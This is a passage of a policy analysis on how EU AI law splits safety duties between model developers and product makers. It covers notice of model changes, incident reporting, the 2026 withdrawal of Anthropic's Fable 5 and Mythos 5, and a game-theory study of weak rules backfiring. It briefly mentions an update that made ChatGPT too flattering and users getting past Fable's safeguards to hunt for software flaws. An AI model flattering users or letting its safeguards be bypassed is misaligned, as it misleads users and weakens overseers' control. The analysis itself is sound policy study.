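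The developer may also withdraw a rented version, either by choice or because a government orders it. The AI Act sets no minimum notice for withdrawing or changing a model, so product makers have to negotiate it. In the triage example, the developer gave about 26 weeks. If testing takes 3 weeks, changes to the assistant take 6 and the notified body's assessment takes 26, the company needs 35 weeks and will be 9 weeks late. During that gap, hospitals would have to do without the assistant or use a version that nobody has assessed. A notice period should therefore cover reassessment as well as testing, although keeping old versions running for longer costs the developer money.

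Notice of a model change is useful only if the product maker can tell which version it has. Williams and colleagues recommend that developers version their models clearly, which would also help regulators trace a fault. A developer that makes small changes under the same version name defeats both purposes.

Of the three remedies, only retesting can show whether a new version is safe enough for the product. Running the tests is cheap, but paying doctors to write and mark the cases costs much more. The company could run a smaller set every night to detect changes the developer has not announced. But retesting finds only the kinds of failure the tests cover, as OpenAI found when an update made ChatGPT too flattering.

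Pinning gives the maker time to retest, and with notice, it knows how long it has. Running customers' tests before releasing an update would also help the developer catch faults shared by many products. If the medical company, the robot maker and the hiring-tool vendor each supplied cases with long lists of rules, the developer could see that an update made all three products worse while they were still using the old version. Like a regulator, the customers would have to keep some of their test cases secret.

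## How documents, fault reports and orders pass between model developers and product makers

A model developer may know that its model drops conditions from long lists, while a company that sells a triage assistant built on that model has heard a complaint from only one hospital. EU law requires developers to describe their models to product makers, and requires product makers to report serious incidents to the authorities. It does much less to make product makers tell the developer, or each other, what went wrong.

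### What every product maker can expect to learn

Article 53 of the EU AI Act (consolidated text) requires model developers to give product makers information that provides "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enables them to meet their own duties. An annex to the Act sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, size, architecture and maximum input length, and the type and origin of its training data.

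That minimum list omits test results, which belong in the separate file that the developer keeps for the authorities. In the earlier example, the developer's model drops a rule from 2% of forty-rule lists. The AI Office can ask for that figure, but the medical company has a right to it only if the fault counts as a limitation the company needs to understand. The fault is a limitation in the ordinary sense of the word, but the developer might argue that "the model can make mistakes with complex instructions" describes it well enough. That description would not help an engineer choose between lists of five rules and lists of forty.

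A product maker can ask a model's developer for more information. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice promise to answer such requests within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional, though they may withhold trade secrets.

### What suppliers to high-risk products owe

Article 25 requires the maker of a high-risk system and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Article 25* now lists an "AI model" among the things a third party may supply. Before the amendment of July 2026, the text listed only systems, tools, services, components and processes. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported during the negotiations that parliamentary officials wanted to extend the duty to developers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches.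 Both changes became law, and the fine for a breach can now reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Because Article 25 is outside the Act's chapter on models, national authorities rather than the Commission would probably impose that fine on a model developer.

A different paragraph covers a company that turns another provider's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example by building a CV-ranking tool on a general office assistant. The assistant's provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose "known limitations and failure modes", and give access for testing. The provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers may not turn its assistant into a high-risk system.

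The paragraph on written agreements has no such exception, but it refers only to "necessary information" and does not mention failure modes. The law is thus more specific about what the provider of a finished assistant must disclose than about what the developer of the bare model must, even though the developer is more likely to know why rules go missing. A careful product maker would write known failure modes into the contract. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts, which would help small companies that can't negotiate with a large developer.

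Under Article 53, the developer of a model with freely published weights need not give product makers any documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, though it must still publish a summary of the training content. Article 25 exempts free and open-source tools from its requirement for a written agreement, but expressly not general-purpose models. Read literally, the developer must therefore reach a written agreement with every company that puts its model in a high-risk product, even if it has no general duty to give them documentation. It may not know who those companies are, since anyone can download the weights.

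### The robot maker's weaker position

Article 25 no longer applies to machinery because machinery has left the Act's direct high-risk rules. The European Union's amendment does not require the Commission to carry the article over into machinery law, and the Commission probably could not do so on its own initiative. Its power is to write health and safety requirements for AI in machines, but Article 25 binds a company that may never have made a machine.

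The provisions the Commission must carry over include the quality management provision, which requires a maker to plan for security of supply. Machinery law may therefore end up requiring the robot's maker to manage its model supplier without requiring the supplier to cooperate.

How much this matters depends on the model. Article 53 applies whatever product the model is used in, so a robot maker that rents one still receives the general documentation. But the robot in the example runs a small downloaded model, whose developer is exempt from that duty if the licence is free and open. If the medical company used the same weights, it could at least cite Article 25. The robot's maker could not demand technical documentation from the developer under either article, so it would have to rely on its own tests or pay a specialist supplier to vouch for the controller.

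### Direct agreements or a chain

A product maker may never deal with the developer. The medical company might rent the model from a cloud business that hosts models from many developers, or build on a chatbot that another firm made from the model. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) compares two ways for information to reach the product maker. Either every supplier reports directly to the maker of the high-risk product, or each company collects information from its supplier and passes it on to its customer.

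The wording of Article 25 suggests direct agreements between the maker and each supplier, but Schnurr recommends using the chain of contracts between companies and their suppliers. These contracts already exist, and each company knows its own suppliers best. A maker can't sign a contract with a company it doesn't know about, and an AI agent may call an outside web service whose owner doesn't know that a high-risk product is using it. Schnurr would also apply Article 25 only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the maker concerning the high-risk system. Otherwise, rules written for medical devices and recruitment could spread to the whole digital services market.

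That concern is reasonable for a search engine that an agent happens to consult, but less convincing for the model at the centre of the product. If the medical company rents the model through a cloud host, the developer would owe the company no duty under Article 25 on this reading, and Schnurr concedes that the article largely does not cover what companies further up the chain owe one another. The amended text also covers any third party that supplies a model "used or integrated" in a high-risk system, without limiting this to the maker's direct suppliers.

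Information can also get lost on the way. Suppose a warning has to pass from the developer to a cloud host, then to a firm that fine-tunes the model, and then to the medical company. If each of these three handoffs succeeds 90% of the time, the warning has a 73% chance (0.9^3) of arriving. The developer could avoid this by notifying the medical company directly of the few faults that affect safety, while routine documents could still go through the chain.

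Schnurr suggests sharing information in different ways depending on how sensitive it is. General facts can go on a public page that states which model version they describe, and test results can go to individual customers under a confidentiality agreement. A regulator or a trusted outside body could check the most sensitive material, such as unfixed security flaws, and confirm to the maker that the developer has dealt with them. But Article 25 gives no clear legal basis for reporting to a regulator instead of the maker.

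The developer has to tell customers about an update or a newly found fault unprompted, because they don't know to ask. After an accident, only the product maker knows what happened, so it has to ask the developer for what it needs, which may include the record of exactly what the model received and returned. Makers of high-risk systems have to keep such logs, but only those under their control. Schnurr notes that a company that rents a model typically can't see the logs on the developer's side.

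### Who hears about an incident

The Act requires a hospital or employer that identifies a serious incident to tell the product's maker immediately. The maker must then report it to the authority in the country where it happened, within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 if someone has died. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the maker must also investigate and correct the problem, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

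The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) includes misclassifications and unexpected behaviour among the possible causes of a serious incident. It also covers indirect harm, such as when a system wrongly rates a patient as low-risk and a doctor then misses an illness. A triage assistant that drops a rule would fit this description even if its software never crashed. The draft would limit discrimination reports to infringements that significantly affect people's rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their sex or ethnicity.

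According to the draft, the first aim of these reports is to give early warning of harmful patterns. But the makers of the three products containing the same model would report under different laws.

| Incident | Law that governs the report | Who hears first | Does the Commission hear under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The triage assistant drops the rule about infants and a child dies | Medical-device law | The medical-device authority | Unclear |
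| The robot controller ignores a half-hidden worker | Machinery rules that the Commission has yet to write | Depends on those rules | Depends on those rules |
| The hiring tool rejects older applicants at many employers | AI Act | A national market authority | Yes |
| The model developer's own hiring tool does the same | AI Act | The AI Office | Yes, directly |

For medical devices, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, since device law already requires reports of deaths and injuries. National authorities must notify the Commission of "any serious incident". That could include a death they learn about through device law, but the Act is unclear, so only the hiring tool's incidents are certain to reach the Commission.

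Article 73 doesn't require anyone to tell the model's developer, or the other companies that use the model, about a serious incident. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and the Commission has published a template for these reports, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But the developer can report only what it finds out. Its own records may show that a hospital sent a list of forty rules and received an answer that ignored one of them, but they won't show that the patient was sent home.

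Product makers have reasons not to report incidents. A company that tells the developer about a death gives evidence to a possible opponent in court, and one that tells competitors gives them a sales argument. Schnurr wants contracts to cover information passing in both directions between supplier and product maker, including news of incidents in other products with the same input. Schnurr also suggests a shared, industry-run incident database like those in aviation and cybersecurity, with a standard reporting form and safeguards to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

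### Fifty products and one rare fault

An example shows how much a shared database could add. Suppose that 50 products contain one model, each product is used 20,000 times a month, and a fault in the model appears once in every 100,000 uses. For a single product, the expected number of cases in a month is:

20,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.2

The chance that its maker sees two or more cases, the least that might suggest a pattern, follows from the Poisson formula for rare events:

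1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2) = 1.8%

The 50 products together have a million uses and about ten cases a month. In a typical month, 41 makers see no cases, eight see one each, and one sees two. A single maker waits five months on average for its first case, while the pooled reports gain a new one every three days.

Pooling reports within one sector or country gives only part of this advantage. If 20 of the products are medical devices, the medical authorities together would see about four cases a month, and each country's authority would see fewer if it looked only at its own reports.

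The Act's reports would also miss most of the cases, because makers have to report only serious incidents. If one case in ten caused serious harm, the 50 makers together would report about one case a month. Medical-device law partly deals with this by requiring makers to report a significant rise in less serious incidents, but each maker looks for a rise only in its own product's incidents. A database meant to find shared faults would therefore have to accept reports of near misses.

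The ten cases would also have to stand out from the other reports in the database. If each product also drew five reports a month of unrelated wrong answers, the ten would be mixed in with 250 others. They would be easy to find if each report included the model's name, its version and a description of the failure, such as "ignored one condition out of more than thirty", but very hard to find if people reported only that the product had given bad advice.

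A count of fault reports can also mislead. If half of all AI products contain one company's model, about half of all reports will name it even if the model is no worse than others. Investigators therefore need to know how often people use each model as well as how often it fails. Developers and cloud hosts have usage figures for rented models, which is one reason to involve them, but nobody has such figures for downloaded weights. CERRE (2025) argues that the platforms that host large numbers of models could be pivotal for monitoring risks and sharing information, although the Act hardly mentions them.

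### Who can order a repair

Once authorities have connected the reports, the model still has to be corrected. A national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving an incident report. It can order the product's maker to correct the product, withdraw it from sale or recall it, but it can't order the developer to correct the model, because only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

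The authority can involve the Commission in two ways. If it can't finish an investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information, and the AI Office has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. It can also ask the Commission to use its powers over the developer, but those powers are clearest for systemic risks, and a tendency to drop instructions may not be one. After ten reports in ten countries, ten product makers will most likely each add their own workaround, leaving the model unchanged. The developer may well fix the fault voluntarily if someone tells it about the problem, since its customers want it fixed.

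Enforcing the Act is simpler when one company makes both the model and the product, because the AI Office has sole responsibility. The European Union's amendment extends this to companies in the same corporate group, and also gives the AI Office authority over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. But the exceptions are wide. National authorities remain responsible for AI in products under the Annex I laws, AI that manages critical infrastructure, AI for the courts, and certain systems used by police forces, border agencies and banks.

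If a developer sells a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office can examine the tool and the model together and order changes to both. If an independent software firm sells an almost identical tool built on the same model, a national authority supervises that tool. A defect in the model could then lead to two investigations, but only the AI Office could examine the model and order changes to it.

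Coordination between the authorities also has weak points. Makers supervised by the AI Office send it their incident reports, and it forwards the information to the authority of the country where the maker or its representative is based. If a tool from a company based in Ireland harms applicants in Spain, the amendment requires the AI Office to inform the Irish authority but does not mention the Spanish one. The Spanish authority might hear of the harm from local employers or applicants and could then send the AI Office a reasoned request to act. The AI Office would have up to four months to say whether it intends to act, and at 20,000 uses a month, the tool could process another 80,000 applications in that time. The AI Office must, however, notify the Spanish authority before it recalls a tool from the Spanish market.

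### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

An order to a model developer can quickly affect every user. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

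The legal basis was export control law, which is meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison had a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. In the log he published (Willison, 2026), the model answers at 9:57 p.m. and is unavailable at 9:59, less than five hours after the directive arrived. The error message included advice to switch to an older model, Opus 4.8.

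Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government had published no evidence to check its account against. Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reported that both supporters and opponents of AI regulation objected to the order.

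The order to the developer reached every product that used Fable 5, including any the government had never heard of. A recall of the finished products could not have worked as fast, because an authority would first have had to find them.

It also affected products in which the alleged danger was small. The concern was that users could get past the model's safeguards and search software for flaws. A triage assistant that accepts only patient records and returns one of five urgency levels gives its users little chance to do that, but it would still have stopped working. A product that switched automatically to Opus 4.8 would have kept running, but on a model that its maker might never have tested for the task. If the EU's high-risk duties had already applied, a medical company in that position would have had a few hours to get the replacement assessed, instead of the 26 weeks in the earlier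 example.

EU law gives a developer at least ten working days to respond before the Commission restricts or recalls its model, unless the matter is urgent. People who depend on products built on the model would benefit more from a narrower order, such as one that blocked only certain uses or gave hospitals longer to switch. A developer that hosts its own model can often tell its customers apart, so such an order is technically possible.

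A government can order a developer to stop offering a model's weights for download, but copies already in use will keep working. If a robot runs one of those copies, an authority would have to act against the robot's maker.

### Safety data on chemicals

A solvent, like an AI model, may go into thousands of products whose makers its manufacturer never meets. The EU has regulated such substances since 2007 under a regulation known as REACH. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit data on its hazards. Companies that supply the same substance normally register it jointly and share the test data, so that they don't repeat animal tests.

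The supplier of a hazardous substance must give its customers a safety data sheet with 16 standard sections, covering subjects such as first aid, storage and toxicity. For larger quantities, the sheet must also describe the conditions under which each known use is safe. If the supplier learns of a new hazard, it must revise the sheet without delay and send it to everyone it has supplied in the past 12 months.

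Information also travels up the supply chain. A customer can tell its supplier how it uses the substance, and the supplier then has to assess that use or explain why it can't support the use. A customer that prefers to keep its use secret can assess the risk itself, but generally has to notify the agency. Anyone in the chain who learns of a new hazard, or finds that the recommended precautions may be inadequate, must inform the next company up.

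In the case of the dropped instruction, these rules would require the medical company to tell its cloud host that the model ignores rules in long lists. The host would have to tell the developer, and the developer would have to warn every customer from the past year, including the hiring tool's maker. The AI Act has no equivalent of either duty. The burden would be small because companies would only have to pass on what they already know, and neither duty would depend on anyone deciding whether a fault is "systemic".

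Chemicals are easier to describe than models. A solvent has the same flash point in every factory, so a laboratory can measure it once. A model's error rate depends on the instructions it is given, so a data sheet for a model would have to give results for several typical conditions, such as rule lists of different lengths. The sheet would also go out of date with each new version of the model. Even for chemicals, a legal duty does not guarantee good information. About a third of the data sheets checked in an EU-wide inspection project in 2023 had defects.

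### Critical suppliers to banks

Financial regulators faced a similar problem when thousands of banks and insurers moved their computing to a few cloud companies. Each bank's supervisor could check that bank's contracts, but nobody supervised the shared suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, deals with this in two steps.

Every financial firm must keep a register of its contracts for digital services and submit it to its supervisor. The registers also cover important subcontractors, so supervisors can find a company that supplies many banks indirectly. The three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets use the registers to designate critical suppliers. They base this decision on how many important firms depend on a supplier and how hard it would be to replace.

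One of the three authorities leads oversight of each designated supplier. It can demand information, inspect premises and issue recommendations. It can also impose daily penalties on a supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation. The recommendations are not binding, but if a supplier ignores them, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or end their use of the service.

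The UK's regime for "critical third parties" started in the same month. The Treasury designates the suppliers, and the Bank of England and two other regulators supervise them and can give them binding directions. A designated supplier must report serious incidents to the regulators and also to the affected financial firms, a step missing from Article 73.

The first DORA list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialised model developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. Google develops the Gemini models and rents them out through its cloud, so one large model developer is arguably already under this oversight, though it was listed for its cloud business. The UK had designated no suppliers by January 2026, when a House of Commons committee criticised the Treasury for the delay and urged it to designate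 the major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year.

The registers may be the most useful part of these rules for AI, because they let an authority look up which banks depend on a supplier. The EU's public database of high-risk AI covers only the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and the Act does not require makers to enter which general-purpose model their system contains. If it did, and if medical devices and machines had a similar register, an authority with one report about a model could find the other products that contain it within minutes.

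DORA would also have reduced the disruption from a withdrawal like that of Fable 5, because it requires banks to have an exit plan for any supplier that supports a critical function. It is less suited to dealing with wrong answers, because financial regulators worry mainly about outages, lost data and attacks. A model that fails to apply one condition in a loan policy, without anyone noticing, causes none of these, so a bank could meet every continuity requirement and still reject customers who qualify.

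## How a safety rule on one firm changes the effort of the other

A safety duty on one firm can also change how much effort other firms put into safety. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, researcher Benjamin Laufer imagines a food-safety law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their suppliers. The suppliers might then relax their own checks because they expect the restaurants to catch any problem, a behavior economists call free-riding.

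In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) study the same problem as a game between a model developer and a product maker. They prove that a weak safety rule on the product maker alone can make the product less safe than no rule. They call a rule weak if the minimum it sets is no higher than the safety level the two firms would reach without it.

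### The rules of the game

The regulator first announces its minimum safety levels. The developer then builds a model with some level of performance and safety. The product maker can add to both but can't reduce either. Finally, the firms sell the product and divide the revenue in a fixed proportion. Either firm can withdraw, in which case both get nothing.

Safety here means investment that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as filters or research into unsafe uses. Performance means how well the product does its job.

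| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α₀, β₀ | Performance and safety of the model when the developer hands it over |
| α₁, β₁ | Performance and safety of the finished product |
| r | Revenue from the finished product |
| δ | The developer's share of the revenue, between 0 and 1 |
| φ₀, φ₁ | What the developer and the product maker each spend on their own investment |
| θ_G | Minimum safety of the developer's model |
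| θ_D | Minimum safety of the finished product, which the product maker must ensure |

Each firm's payoff is its share of the revenue minus its own costs:

Developer: U_G = δ × r(α₁, β₁) − φ₀(α₀, β₀)

Product maker: U_D = (1 − δ) × r(α₁, β₁) − φ₁(α₁ − α₀, β₁ − β₀)

In the basic case, each unit of performance or safety earns 1, the firms share revenue equally, and an investment costs its own square, so each further improvement costs more than the last:

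U_G = ½(α₁ + β₁) − α₀² − β₀²

U_D = ½(α₁ + β₁) − (α₁ − α₀)² − (β₁ − β₀)²

The units are abstract, so a safety level of 0.5 does not mean that half of all products are safe.

Without rules, a firm that adds an amount x of safety earns ½x and pays x². The difference is greatest at x = 0.25, so each firm adds 0.25 and the product's safety reaches 0.5. Each firm's profit from safety is ½ × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875. It makes the same profit from performance, for a total of 0.375.

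### A minimum of 0.4 on the product maker

Suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4. The rule looks harmless because the firms already reach 0.5. But the product maker now has to reach 0.4 even if the developer does nothing, and the developer knows this. The developer compares its payoffs from safety:

Investing 0.25 as before: ½ × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875

Investing nothing: ½ × 0.4 − 0 = 0.2

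The other firm invests nothing, so the product maker raises safety from 0 to 0.4 alone. It earns ½ × 0.4 − 0.4² = 0.04 from safety, which is still better than walking away. The rule therefore lowers the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.4.

The same comparison gives the full range of minimums that make the product less safe. With a minimum of θ_D, a developer that invests nothing earns ½θ_D from safety, which exceeds 0.1875 when θ_D is above 0.375. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a minimum of 0.5 or more can't reduce safety below its original level. The rule therefore reduces safety when the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5. The loss is largest just above 0.375, where the product loses a quarter of its safety.

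| Minimum on the developer | Minimum on the finished product | Developer adds | Product maker adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Product maker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| None | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3875 | 0.2275 |
| None | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4875 | 0.1275 |
| 0.4 | None | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.3525 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.425 | 0.365 |
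| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

With a minimum of 0.4 on the product, the developer gains 0.0125 and the product maker loses 0.1475. The product maker pays 0.4² = 0.16 for the safety, twice the 0.08 that the two firms would pay in total if each added 0.2.

A minimum of 0.6 makes the product safer, but the developer still contributes nothing to safety. It can keep contributing nothing until the minimum reaches 0.75, where the product maker's total payoff falls to zero. Above 0.75, the developer must invest in safety again or lose the product maker as a customer.

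In this game, a minimum safety level imposed only on the developer never makes the finished product less safe. The product maker adds 0.25 units of safety no matter how safe the model is, so all the safety the developer is required to add reaches the finished product. But if the minimum is above about 0.86, the developer drops out and there is no product.

### Minimums on both firms

If the regulator requires a safety level of 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, each firm adds 0.5. Safety doubles, and each firm's payoff rises from 0.375 to 0.4375. Both firms gain because each had been investing less than would maximize their combined payoff. An extra unit of safety earns the pair 1, but the firm that adds it receives only half.

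The rule on the developer does not have to be strict to keep the minimum on the product from backfiring. If the developer must provide at least g, it gains from cutting back to g only when the product minimum exceeds 0.375 + 2g². Requiring the developer to keep providing what it did before, g = 0.25, is enough because it raises this threshold to 0.5, which eliminates the range where the product minimum backfires.

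The developer may still prefer a rule on its customer alone. It earns 0.4875 under a minimum of 0.6 on the finished product, more than it earns when both firms must invest 0.5. A developer's support for product rules is therefore weak evidence that those rules are best for safety.

### Why a promise is not enough

Both firms would gain if each added 0.5, but a voluntary agreement to do so would not hold because the product maker moves last. Once the developer has invested 0.5, the product maker earns 0.4375 if it keeps its promise and 0.5 if it adds only 0.25. In the second case the developer earns 0.3125, less than it would without any agreement. The developer foresees this and goes back to investing 0.25. Laufer and colleagues compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each act in their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The rule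 works as a commitment device because it makes both promises binding.

A contract between the firms might serve the same purpose as a safety rule. In the game, the firms can agree only on how to divide revenue, and Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that other contracts could produce different results. If a regulator can measure safety well enough to enforce a minimum, a court could perhaps enforce a contract that sets the same minimum. The case for regulation is stronger where the regulator can see things a customer can't, as the European Commission can when it uses its power to test a model.

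### The general theorem and the simulations

The theorem covers games in which each firm's cost has the form:

c_αα × α² + 2 × c_αβ × α × β + c_ββ × β²

In this formula, α and β are the amounts of performance and safety the firm adds. The coefficients c_αα and c_ββ set the cost of each on its own. The interaction term c_αβ is positive if safety work makes performance more expensive, and negative if it makes performance cheaper. If r_α and r_β are the revenues from a unit of performance and a unit of safety, the condition for each firm is:

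c_αβ < the smallest of √(c_αα × c_ββ), c_αα × r_β/r_α and c_ββ × r_α/r_β

When this condition holds, both firms invest in safety and performance without any rule, and some weak minimum on the product maker alone will backfire. If all the other coefficients are 1, the condition is c_αβ < 1. A second theorem shows that slightly higher minimums on both firms raise both payoffs, provided the interaction term is also not too strongly negative.

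The theorem as printed puts the safety minimum that backfires just below the developer's own unregulated investment, which is 0.25 in the basic case. That minimum would change nothing, because the developer already exceeds it. The proof in a preprint by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) instead uses a minimum just below the finished product's unregulated safety level, 0.5, which agrees with the worked example.

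Laufer and colleagues also solved the basic game for 105,651 combinations of minimums. By the formulas above, slightly less than 1% of them backfire. That share isn't the probability that a real law will backfire, since legislators don't choose minimums at random and may well prefer levels that industry already meets.

In another 49,686 games, the firms chose how to divide revenue after hearing the rule. They used one of three methods: picking the division with the largest total payoff, the largest product of the two payoffs, or the best result for the worse-off firm. Some rules backfired under all three methods, but only in a narrow range and with modest losses of safety. Rules that benefited both firms were more common.

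In an earlier version of the preprint, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found that the backfiring range widens as the developer's share of revenue, δ, grows. With the basic costs, the range runs from 0.5 − δ/4 to 0.5. If the medical company pays 5% of its revenue to rent the model, the range is only 0.4875 to 0.5, and the product can lose at most 2.5% of its safety. The loss is small because a developer with so small a share invests little in the product's safety even without the rule.

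### One developer and three products

The proofs are for a single product maker, but the developer's payoff formula can include revenue from several, so the game can be applied to the triage assistant, the robot controller and the hiring tool. Suppose all three have the basic costs and revenues, and the developer pays only once for safety in the shared model.

Without rules, each unit of safety in the model now earns the developer 0.5 from each of the three products, or 1.5 in total. The developer therefore invests 0.75 in safety and each product maker adds 0.25, so each product reaches a total safety of 1.

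Now suppose the regulator requires the triage assistant alone to reach 1.1. The medical company has to meet that level whatever the developer does, so extra safety in the model earns the developer more only from the other two products. Its best investment falls to 0.5:

| Product | Final safety without rules | Final safety with a minimum of 1.1 on triage |
|---|---|---|
| Triage assistant | 1 | 1.1 |
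| Robot controller | 1 | 0.75 |
| Hiring tool | 1 | 0.75 |

The triage rule makes the assistant safer but makes the robot and the hiring tool less safe, which the medical device authority would have no reason to notice. If the regulator also required the developer to keep investing 0.75, the other two products would stay at 1 and the triage assistant would still reach 1.1. This is a stronger argument than the single-product case for placing some duty on the developer for faults that start in a shared model.

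### How far the assumptions hold

In the game, safety is a single number that either firm can raise. This is reasonable for some work, such as checking answers before users see them. It is much less realistic for a model's tendency to drop one rule from a long list, because the medical company can only work around that tendency.

This limitation could make the backfiring worse or less likely. If the regulator's tests miss the dropped rule, the medical company can meet the minimum by improving something else, and the fault stays in the product. But if the tests detect the fault and only the developer can repair it, the developer can't leave the work to the medical company, because the product would never reach the market. The assumption that a product maker can't reduce safety is also too optimistic, because fine-tuning can reduce it.

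Competition between developers would probably reduce free-riding. A product maker that has to meet a minimum saves money by starting from a safer model, so it has a reason to leave a developer that cuts back on safety. Laufer and colleagues consider this plausible but did not include competition in their game. Competition would have this effect only if product makers could compare the safety of models, and the information EU law guarantees them does not have to include test results.

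The assumption that customers pay for safety matters even more. If they paid nothing for it, neither firm would invest in safety without a rule, so no rule could make the product less safe. A rule therefore risks backfiring mainly where customers already pay for safety. A hospital may well pay more for a triage assistant that makes fewer mistakes, but an employer has less reason to pay for a hiring tool that treats older applicants fairly, since the applicants bear most of the harm. Liability could change that by making the firms pay for the harm. The claim that stricter rules can benefit both firms depends on the same assumption, because their extra profit comes from customers who pay for the extra safety.

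Finally, the game assumes that every product maker obeys the rule or leaves the market. Suppose the minimum is 0.4, but the developer thinks its customer might ignore the rule and add only the usual 0.25. If the developer invests nothing, it earns 0.2 from safety when the customer complies and 0.125 when it doesn't, compared with 0.1875 if it invests as usual. It therefore gains by cutting back only if the chance of compliance is above (0.1875 − 0.125) ÷ (0.2 − 0.125) = 83%. Free-riding may thus be more tempting with the triage assistant, which a notified body examines, than with the self-assessed hiring tool. Lax enforcement is a poor remedy because it also lets the product maker do less.

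### What it means for existing laws

Press coverage made the result sound broader than it is. *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that developers "tend to cut corners" when governments regulate only the companies that use their models. The game shows that developers could have a reason to do so, but it contains no data on what they do. The headline is too strong even in theory, because a minimum of 0.3 on the product maker has no effect in the basic case and a weak rule on the developer does no harm. Laufer and colleagues call their findings existence results, meaning proofs that something can happen, and warn against reading them as policy advice.

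The EU AI Act regulates both developers and product makers, but its duties for developers set no minimum for ordinary reliability. For a fault such as the dropped instruction, EU law will therefore resemble a rule on the product maker alone once the high-risk duties begin. Whether those duties will be weak in the game's sense depends on how safe the products would have been without them, which nobody has measured. California's and New York's laws resemble a rule on the developer alone, but only for catastrophic risks.

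The game also measures only the safety of the finished product, so it leaves out harm during development, such as the attacks in the summer of 2026. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments had gone wrong. No rule on product makers could have prevented these incidents.

Laufer argues against asking which single company is best placed to prevent a harm, because a rule on one company changes what the others do. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer for policymakers, instead recommends identifying the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it as precisely as possible. The primer's advice works well for a robot that fails in a cold store, because the developer could do little to prevent the failure. Laufer's approach works better for dropped instructions, which the developer can make rarer and the product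 maker can catch.

The game also leaves out political effects, because the regulator acts only once. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* points out that weak rules might make stronger ones easier to pass, or might persuade people that the problem is solved. The evidence does not clearly favour either view. A rule that slightly reduces safety at first could still be worthwhile if it led to better rules on both firms.

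Laufer and colleagues write that AI safety regulation had few observable effects when they submitted their paper, so they looked for comparisons elsewhere. In the 1990s, American courts held the online service Prodigy liable for users' posts because it moderated them, while its competitor CompuServe, which did not moderate, escaped liability. Congress responded with Section 230, which protects online services from such liability, partly because the rulings gave companies a reason to stop moderating. The rulings show that a poorly designed rule can discourage safety work, but Prodigy's effort exposed it to liability, whereas the developer in the game cuts back because another firm has to do the work.

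Laufer and colleagues' second comparison is closer. In 2020, ride and delivery platforms spent record amounts supporting California's Proposition 22, which gave drivers modest benefits but classified them as contractors instead of employees. Laufer and colleagues also mention crashes involving Amazon's delivery contractors. Amazon denied liability for the crashes, although it set strict terms for the contractors' work. In both cases, large companies stood to gain from leaving duties with their contractors, but neither case shows that a weak rule reduced safety.

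The EU's high-risk duties could provide a better test from December 2027. Researchers could measure how often new models fail to follow rules in long lists before and after that date, and compare the trend with progress on abilities that matter little to regulated products. If developers were free-riding, progress on long lists should slow relative to progress on those other abilities.

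## Who pays when a built-in model causes harm

Liability law decides who must compensate a person after an injury. A court can examine one accident and ask what was defective and who supplied it, so the law does not have to choose in advance between regulating the model and regulating the product. Both the EU and the United States apply strict liability to defective products, which means the injured person must prove a defect but not carelessness. The maker of the finished product usually has to pay, and sometimes the supplier of the defective part does too.

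### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

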